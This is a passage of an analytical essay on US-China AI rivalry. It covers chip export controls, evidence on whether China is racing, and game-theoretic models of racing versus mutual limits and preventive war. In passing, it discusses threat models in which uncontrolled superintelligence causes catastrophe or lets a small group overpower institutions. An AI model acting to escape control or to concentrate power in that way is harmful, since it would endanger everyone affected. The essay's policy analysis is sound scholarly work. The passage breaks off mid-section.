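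All this shows why autocratic leaders might fear a rival's AI lead, but there is much less direct evidence that Chinese leaders expect the United States to overthrow them *with AI*. Triolo judged in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications.

### How Beijing reads the chip controls

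China has complained much more openly about chips. In October 2022 the United States introduced sweeping controls on exporting advanced chips to China. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. He argued that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

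According to Triolo in The Cairo Review, the controls grew out of two ideas. One was that governments could control AI by controlling the computing power it needs, which researchers first proposed to prevent misuse by anyone. The other was that the United States could exploit "choke points", the supply-chain steps that only a few companies can perform. Over time policymakers made China the main target. American officials justified the controls by citing military uses, such as supercomputers that could model weapons.

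Beijing could interpret a chip control as an attempt to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons, or as an attempt to keep China behind. A rule that affected only military buyers would support the first interpretation, but the US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 goes much further. It officially covers "remote access to American super intelligence technology", and Washington now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. As CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) explains, data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips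 will end up in China.

If the United States could enforce the rule perfectly, it would put nearly 40 percent of China's expected supply of advanced computing power at risk. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its supply from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

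China responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry objected that the United States had stretched the concept of national security and departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan".

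Neither ministry accused the United States of planning to attack China or overthrow its government. That is weak evidence of what Beijing fears, because ministries answering a trade rule will use the language of trade whatever they fear in private, and Xi was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Their complaints show that Beijing expects Washington to use its lead to stop China from developing, or at least wants others to believe that it will.

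Chinese state media made a broader accusation after Amodei's September essay. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in technology and exclude China from the governance of AI, Chen reported. China Daily, another state newspaper, compared Amodei's proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". China Daily still wanted the two countries to work together on risks that neither could manage alone, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports.

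These complaints about American dominance suggest that China could refuse limits for a reason other than fear of conquest. If Beijing thinks an American proposal is designed to keep China in second place, it can reject the proposal simply as a bad bargain.

American policy has also been too inconsistent to reveal a settled plan. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In May it withdrew a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips two days before the rule was due to take effect. It later allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China under conditions. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, took the repeated loosening as a sign that Washington had not consistently tried to race. The November rule weakens their case, but Chinese planners have now seen the policy change direction several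 times.

Export controls can also lead to calls for more controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models despite the restrictions, Amodei wrote that its success made export controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. If Chinese progress is a reason to tighten controls, and tighter controls give China a reason to become self-sufficient, the result is a security dilemma.

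### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In its 2017 development plan, China's State Council, or cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's military also wants AI. Chinese officials wrote in their 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's national congress that China would speed up its development of uncrewed and intelligent weapons. In the white paper, China also promised never to seek hegemony or expansion, but it refused to rule out force against Taiwan, which it considers part of China. Such promises are easy to make, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to trust the other's.

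Rendall and colleagues find little public sign, in what China says or does, that it is racing to beat the United States to superintelligence, which is a different goal from leading an industry or modernising an army. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China's economic policy fits their view. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry and public services, with targets for how widely people and firms should use it.

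In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes it can't risk regulating them. Rendall and colleagues compare them to past groups with inside information and a financial interest in exaggerating foreign threats. This financial interest is a good reason to distrust the companies' claims, but the threat could still be real.

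The practices of Chinese companies offer better evidence. Triolo describes the leading developers as civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. That may be too sweeping, since a government can demand their help later. But many of these companies publish their models for anyone to download, and they expected to do much of their computing in rented data centres abroad. A government that wanted to surprise the world with a decisive weapon would be unlikely to train it on foreign computers or release the model publicly. This doesn't rule out a separate secret project, which outsiders might see very little of.

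Dodge and Hochberg make the contrary case. They regard Chinese and American goals for the world order as fundamentally opposed, and argue that the Communist Party is investing in technology and military power to pursue its own, including by planning an invasion of Taiwan. They point to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude model carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group went after about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. A few months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg interpret as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. They think China releases open models partly to damage the business of American companies. (The two authors acknowledge that Claude largely wrote the section of their article that covers these events,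 though they edited it.)

If they are right, China will use AI against American interests. They give much less evidence that it wants a decisive strategic advantage. Spying on 30 organisations is far less than subduing a nuclear power, and an invasion of Taiwan would be terrible but would still be a regional war. Their description of China as a "fast-follower" also suggests that Beijing doesn't regard second place as fatal.

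The public evidence therefore favours Rendall and colleagues on what China has been doing, and Dodge and Hochberg on whether a serious rivalry exists. That evidence could soon be out of date. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence, and they warn that Beijing may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the American story.

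### Whether a state's form of government predicts conquest

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei explaining that he worried about a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". That describes how the Chinese government treats its own citizens. Political scientists have spent decades studying the separate question of whether such governments are also more likely to conquer other countries.

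Established democracies have almost never gone to war with one another, a pattern Michael Doyle set out in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). Most scholars accept the pattern but disagree about the cause. There were few democracies before 1945, and for decades afterwards most of the powerful ones were allies against the Soviet Union, so democracy may not be what kept them at peace. Trade and wealth are other possible explanations.

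Whatever explains the peace between democracies, it does not extend to the United States and China, because democracies have often fought autocracies. Doyle thought that liberal principles could even encourage these wars, since liberals tend to doubt that a government has a right to rule without consent. Scholars still dispute whether democracies are more peaceful overall. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won most of the wars they started, and suggested that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose because voters would punish them. If so, democracies are restrained partly by the fear of losing, which a decisive AI lead would remove.

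Autocracies also differ in how readily they start conflicts. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that personal dictators and military rulers started more conflicts than democracies did, while civilian autocracies in which a party elite could hold the leader to account were about as cautious as democracies. China long fit this cautious type fairly well. It has fit less well since Xi took more power for himself and ended presidential term limits in 2018, which gives American officials reasonable grounds for concern. Putin's Russia is closer to a personal dictatorship, and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an open attempt to take territory and subdue a neighbour.

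Chinese and Russian officials can also point to past American attempts to overthrow governments. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open attempts between 1947 and 1989. Some of the targeted governments, including those of Guatemala and Chile, had been elected. In China itself, the CIA armed and trained Tibetan rebels in the 1950s and 1960s. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, and NATO air strikes helped rebels bring down Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011.

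Foreign-imposed regime change often disappoints the states that attempt it. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that it rarely produces democracy unless the country already has favourable conditions, such as a fairly high income. Downes and O'Rourke found in 2016 that it also seldom improves relations between the intervening state and the target. A careful government might therefore decide against it, but earlier failures did not stop later attempts, so Beijing can't rely on Washington to do so.

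Most of the governments that fell in these cases were far weaker than the states that overthrew them, and nobody has observed how a government behaves when it can subdue a nuclear power. The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to attack the Soviet Union, which is some evidence of restraint. But it had very few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response, so the United States may have held back because its advantage was not decisive.

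## How the prize for being first changes the value of limits

A government that fears what its rival would do with a lead still has to compare life under limits with what it can expect from a race. The expected outcome of a race depends on how much the winner gains, how much the loser suffers, and how likely the race is to end in disaster for everyone. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, and an invented example makes them easier to follow.

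### An invented example

Suppose two evenly matched governments can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. We can give each outcome an illustrative value. Winning the race safely is worth 100. Ending up at the mercy of the rival is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as losing control of the AI. If both hold back under agreed limits, each gets 60.

A government that races alone wins 90 percent of the time, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. The state that holds back has a 10 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. If both race, each wins half the time, but the hurry raises the risk of catastrophe to 30 percent, so the race is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 to each.

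Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives 81 and holding back gives 60. If the rival races, racing gives 35 and holding back gives 9. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 35, although each would get 60 if both held back.

Now make racing more dangerous. Let the risk of catastrophe be 40 percent if one state races and 50 percent if both do. Racing alone is worth 54, holding back alone is worth 6, and a two-way race is worth 25. A government that is sure its rival will hold back now prefers to hold back too, because 60 is more than 54. If it expects the rival to race, it still prefers to race. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back pays when

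60*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 54*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 76 percent. This is the Stag Hunt again, which political scientists also call an assurance game.

Reducing the prize for being first can change a state's best choice as much as raising the risk. If the risks return to the original 10 and 30 percent, but winning is worth only 65 and coming second is worth 50 because the loser stays independent, then holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

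| Version of the example | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize, lower risk | 60 | 81 | 9 | 35 |
| Large prize, higher risk | 60 | 54 | 6 | 25 |
| Small prize, lower risk | 60 | 57 | 46 | 40 |

The claim that fear of conquest prevents arms control assumes that the prize for being first is large. If nuclear weapons would still protect the state that loses the race, it is more accurate to assume a small prize.

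### Why assurances work in one game and fail in the other

Suppose Beijing could prove that it would hold back. With a large prize and lower risk, Washington would still get 81 by racing and only 60 by holding back, so the proof would not change its decision. In this prisoner's dilemma, an assurance would also need backing, such as punishment for a state that raced or guarantees for the loser. With a large prize and higher risk, much weaker evidence could be enough, because Washington would do better to hold back if its confidence in Chinese restraint rose from 50 to 80 percent.

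The payoffs also distinguish two motives for racing, temptation and fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government has both, because it would gain 21 points by racing against a restrained rival and lose 26 by holding back against a racing one. In the assurance game, it would lose 6 points by racing against a restrained rival, so only the fear remains. A government that refuses limits purely because it fears conquest is therefore in an assurance game, and good evidence that its rival will hold back could change its mind. That evidence won't be enough if the government also wants the prize for itself.

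Mutual limits require both governments to see the danger. Suppose Beijing believes the higher risk estimates and Washington believes the lower ones. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing understands this, it will race too, even though it would have preferred mutual limits.

The game between two rivals can also differ from one limit to another. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Once each side can safely retaliate, the decision whether to use them is a Stag Hunt, because each would rather that neither attacked. A government might likewise refuse to stop building powerful AI but agree not to use it against another country's nuclear command systems, if it believed others would refrain too.

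### The leader and the laggard

In reality one state is usually ahead. Suppose winning is worth 100, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The race is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 to the leader and 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 to the laggard. If limits are still worth 60 to each, the leader refuses them even though the laggard wants them.

The leader comes to prefer limits once the risk passes 25 percent, because racing is then worth less to it than the 60 it would get from limits. The laggard would want limits even if racing carried no risk, since a safe race would still be worth only 20 to it. A state's enthusiasm for limits can therefore reflect its position in the race more than its intentions. Dodge and Hochberg suspect this of China, arguing that it gains from slowing everyone else.

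The leader's preference could also change easily. If the laggard caught up a little and the leader's chance of winning fell below 75 percent, the leader would prefer limits even at a 20 percent risk. But if both states thought they had an 80 percent chance of winning, both would refuse limits. At least one would be wrong, and neither would find out until late in the race.

### When shared danger outweighs the prize

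Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) express the same trade-off as a general formula in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

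A country is tempted to accelerate against a slower rival when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating, and the right side is the shared cost. If the extra prize is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 0, and the slower country has a 10 percent chance of being first. Restraint then becomes stable only if the shared cost is more than 40. That threshold falls to 10 if second place is worth 75, or if second place is still worth 0 but the slower country has a 40 percent chance of being first.

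The harm from a catastrophe, *c*, can make mutual restraint stable, but in this model it never gives a country a reason to hold back alone, however large *c* is. If the rival is going to accelerate anyway, both countries will suffer *c* whether or not the other country accelerates too. *c* therefore doesn't affect that country's decision, and accelerating is always better.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its theory of the race on this cancellation. In that model, catastrophe hits both players equally and the loser gets almost nothing, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. A larger catastrophe only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters will fail as warnings, because the winner still takes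 everything. Its proposed remedies are sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

This result is compatible with the finding by Abraham and colleagues that a large enough danger can make cooperation stable, although the two seem to conflict. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes a choice before the race begins and the newer model describes a race already under way. But both models imply that a country that assumes its rival will race will do the same regardless of the danger, and they differ only on whether governments should make that assumption.

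The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the invented example, a second racer does add danger, so a government that holds back makes everyone somewhat safer. But if a single racer creates a 40 percent risk, the risk from a two-way race would have to exceed 88 percent before a government would do better by holding back alone. Unilateral restraint is therefore very hard to justify on these terms.

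Some models produce a race almost by definition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Any state that slows down to improve safety becomes less secure by this measure. The paper justifies the measure by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a more distant one. But the measure leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do, so it cannot show how much danger would lead a government to slow down.

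### What happens when governments choose repeatedly

Governments can revise their plans every year, so they face each other repeatedly. In many games, repetition helps rivals cooperate because each can punish cheating later. AGI limits this effect, because once someone has built it, there may be no later rounds to punish cheating.

Abraham and colleagues therefore added a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Let *g* be what a country earns per round when both develop at the baseline pace, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

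((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g*

Suppose the expression in square brackets is worth 10, so that the prize slightly outweighs the danger. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in the next round, the payoff from a steady pace needs to exceed the payoff from accelerating by only a little over 1 point. If that chance is 50 percent, the gap must be more than 10 points, and if it is 10 percent, more than 90. So in a prisoner's dilemma, believing that AGI is near makes restraint much harder.

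If the danger outweighs the prize, the expression in brackets is negative and the effect reverses. Suppose accelerating also earns companies more money in the meantime, so that *g* is negative too. The government then has little reason to give up that money if AGI is distant, but more reason if AGI is near, because the danger counts for more. Telling leaders that AGI is coming soon could therefore strengthen the case for or against limits, depending on what they think AGI will do.

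Abraham and colleagues also considered a strategy in which both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This strategy can keep both at the baseline pace when AGI is far off and both do better at that pace, provided each country notices when the other speeds up.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic result. Root begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse.

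The two RAND papers disagree about repetition, perhaps because they give governments different choices. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can only choose how fast to develop AGI, and its partner can respond by speeding up. In Root's model, a country can also damage its rival, and a repeated contest gives it more chances to do so. But Root also finds that if the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time, they could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In both papers, cooperation becomes easier when governments see more danger in AGI itself.

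### Who would accept a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies game theory to a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a ban.

In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to maximise safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if *W* is 1. In a catastrophe everyone loses *C*, which can be larger than 1. When technological uncertainty, σ, is low, a small advantage in speed or capability nearly settles who wins, but the outcome is less predictable when σ is high.

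Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and *P* a state's chance of winning if both pause. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

The authors set *r* at 15 percent. With evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and σ at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. This means that for a state not to race, catastrophe has to be worse than defeat by about 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. A ruling party that considers its own overthrow as bad as human extinction has a *C* of 0, so it would race.

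The threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, or if σ doubles to 0.2. It rises to about 2.9 if the risk of catastrophe is only 5 percent. Under the original assumptions, a state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were at least 8.9. Mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a range the authors call "Trust".

Their results for unequal states conflict with the invented example. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when both pause, it will match the laggard's pause once *C* exceeds about 0.04, but the laggard will match the leader's pause only once *C* reaches about 3.1. The leader has much less to gain from cheating, because racing against a paused laggard would raise its chance of winning only from 80 to 95 percent. Racing against a paused leader would raise the laggard's chance from 20 to 53 percent.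 Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The laggard wants limits in one calculation and resists them in the other, partly because the simple leader-and-laggard comparison left out cheating. The two calculations also differ in what a limit does to the lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes development safer but keeps the leader's advantage, so the leader still expects to win 80 percent of the time. In the invented example, limits end the contest and leave both states with 60.

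Real proposals differ in the same way. Amodei's slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead, so Beijing could object to it even if it feared superintelligence. A permanent ban on superintelligence would do more to cancel that lead, so the United States would give up more and Beijing would have less reason to object.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of growing concern, but signing a declaration requires very little of a government, and Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as soon as he returned to office. The same warnings can also make the prize for being first look larger, because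 a government that becomes convinced superintelligence could destroy humanity may become equally convinced that superintelligence could defeat China.

### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

An older model, from the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), explains when a state that is behind gambles. Two states learn more about a risky technology over time. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is below 1, so losing is never as bad as disaster.

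A laggard usually waits if it has little chance of winning or could accept its rival's victory. A laggard is dangerous when it would hate to lose and still has a decent chance of winning if it cuts corners. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then compete with technology it understands better. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, think the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are almost level.

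Chip controls might reduce the risk of a reckless gamble if they left China too far behind to compete, but might increase it if China were behind and still in contention. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning their results into a general rule about widening or narrowing gaps. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, since in their model lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely.

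They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states deploy it. Above 17 percent, they can settle into a pattern in which the laggard waits, and above about 20 percent the leader can wait as well. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore move both states from waiting to deploying. Much larger safety improvements would still help, because the technology would then be safe enough even if everyone used it.

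Safety research and limits therefore don't always support each other. A modest improvement in safety can remove a government's reason for accepting limits without removing the danger. In the invented leader-and-laggard example, reducing the risk from 26 to 24 percent would make the leader refuse limits.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

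If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. It would also be terrible to lose control of an AI that could defeat the world's armies. Its abilities would probably have to grow very quickly to stay ahead of every rival's countermeasures, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if everything went well abroad, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose for an American government racing to protect democracy.

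They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two values. That would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their own explanation.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore think even imperfect detection of cheating could be enough.

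But their optimism depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. They assume elsewhere that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet this payoff is only one point worse than the payoff for a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −100, a state would need to be about 93 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it would do so itself.

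Their argument also doesn't show how large the danger is, since they take no position on how likely loss of control would be. They give a good reason to think that a bigger prize comes with a bigger risk. But the large-prize version of the invented example becomes an assurance game only if the risk to a lone racer exceeds 33 percent. A government that accepted all their reasoning but put the risk at 15 percent would still be in a prisoner's dilemma on those numbers.

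Their own example shows how a rational government could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, racing carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent chance, so Washington races. An assurance that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

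The physicist Arthur Compton would have rejected how Washington values those outcomes. Discussing the chance that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). The choice between limits and a race depends heavily on whether leaders share his view.

### What nobody can measure

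The models disagree mainly because they use different inputs. Readers can check the mathematics for errors, but they can't look up the size of the winner's prize or the probability of losing control. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, relying on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad. The 15 percent figure is reasonable, but experts have no earlier superintelligences on which to base an estimate.

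Governments know somewhat more about who is ahead, although unreleased AI systems make the comparison uncertain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI competition, assumes a delay before rivals can observe a developer's internal progress. With such a delay, a state could think it was leading when it had fallen behind, and refuse limits it would otherwise have accepted.

Even with a perfect measure of the lead, researchers wouldn't know how the race changes the risk. That depends on whether a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, whether a state that slows down loses most of its chance of winning, and whether the extra time produces better safety methods. Researchers can study these questions with present-day AI, but the answers may not apply to future systems.

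The hardest input to discover is how much each leadership fears defeat compared with catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and a government can't use any of these models to learn what its rival thinks. A government that fears catastrophe far more than defeat might pause even while its rival raced, and a rival that knew this would be tempted to race. Such a government might therefore want to sound more willing to race than it is.

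## Why a promise not to exploit a lead is hard to believe, and when fear leads to attack

If the AI race is an assurance game, a government will hold back once it is confident that its rival will too. Washington and Beijing could each promise restraint, and both might mean it, but the promises would have to hold after one of them had become much stronger. The bargain each side will accept depends on the current balance of power. The winner of the race could reopen that bargain later, and both sides would know this before signing.

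*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed how this problem can lead to war even when both governments would prefer peace.

### How a shift in power undoes a bargain

War destroys things, so some peaceful deal should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war permanently destroys 20 percent of the benefits. Each state can then expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year from fighting, but would get 50 a year from an even split.

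Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. The first is that they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

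Suppose both states know that next year one state's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 90 percent and stay there. That state could then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year from fighting, so it will accept no less in peace, leaving its rival with 28. The rival can get 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year by fighting now. Even if the rising state offers it the whole 100 for the first year, the rival does better to fight if it cares equally about every year and looks more than six years ahead.

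Both states would still do better with a permanent 50–50 split than with war, and the rising state may sincerely offer one. But from the second year it could demand 72 percent, and no court or world government could stop it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general rule behind cases like this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one round of bargaining to the next, by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In his version of Fearon's model, if governments care enough about the future, the state that is losing ground attacks when

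Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the state attacks. If the rival's chance rose only to 70 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and peace would hold.

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the same 40-point shift took ten rounds, each round would bring only 4 points, and the declining state could make a small concession each time. An intelligence explosion would therefore be much harder to bargain over than steady progress to the same point.

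The formula also gives a reason for optimism about evenly matched states. A rival's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so attacking is never worthwhile if war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. The danger is greater if a government thinks it can attack with little loss to itself, for example through sabotage that the victim can't trace.

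Arms limits can create a commitment problem of their own, because a state that accepts them may be less able to resist the next demand. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a bloody war followed. A Chinese official might have a similar worry about giving up advanced chips, and an American official about opening laboratories to inspectors.

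Powell shows that such concessions need not end in war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. The risk of war arises when a single concession shifts the balance suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. As long as war is costly, only a fairly large shift creates this risk. Governments could therefore trade limits on AI more safely in small steps, unless one step crossed a threshold that gave the other side a sudden advantage.

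### Why good intentions do not remove the problem

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if that peace involves no invasion. It does so even though the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is insatiably greedy. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states arm because they can't read each other's intentions.

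Fearon's main example is the First World War. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up their ally Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, Austria would have had to give way once Russia was stronger, and Russia would have been drawn into using its advantage whatever its original motives. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

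If any state would be tempted to use an overwhelming lead in AI, two democracies or two autocracies would find it as hard to believe each other's promises as a democracy and an autocracy would. An opposed form of government does make the loser's fate worse, and may make the winner more likely to go further than demanding better terms.

More information does not always help, either. In the 1930s Britain made repeated concessions while unsure what would satisfy Hitler. Powell points out that war came as Britain grew more confident that Hitler was someone it would rather fight than satisfy. Whether openness reassured Washington and Beijing would likewise depend on what each learned about the other.

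A rising state does have one strong reason to limit itself, which is to avoid being attacked while it rises. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains to prevent such attacks. A state leading in AI could accept limits for the same reason, but the state behind would need some way to ensure the limits lasted.

### When attack looks better than racing or limits

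A frightened government can respond by racing, by seeking limits or by attacking. A simple inequality gives a rough idea of when an attack pays:

s × a × u × L > K

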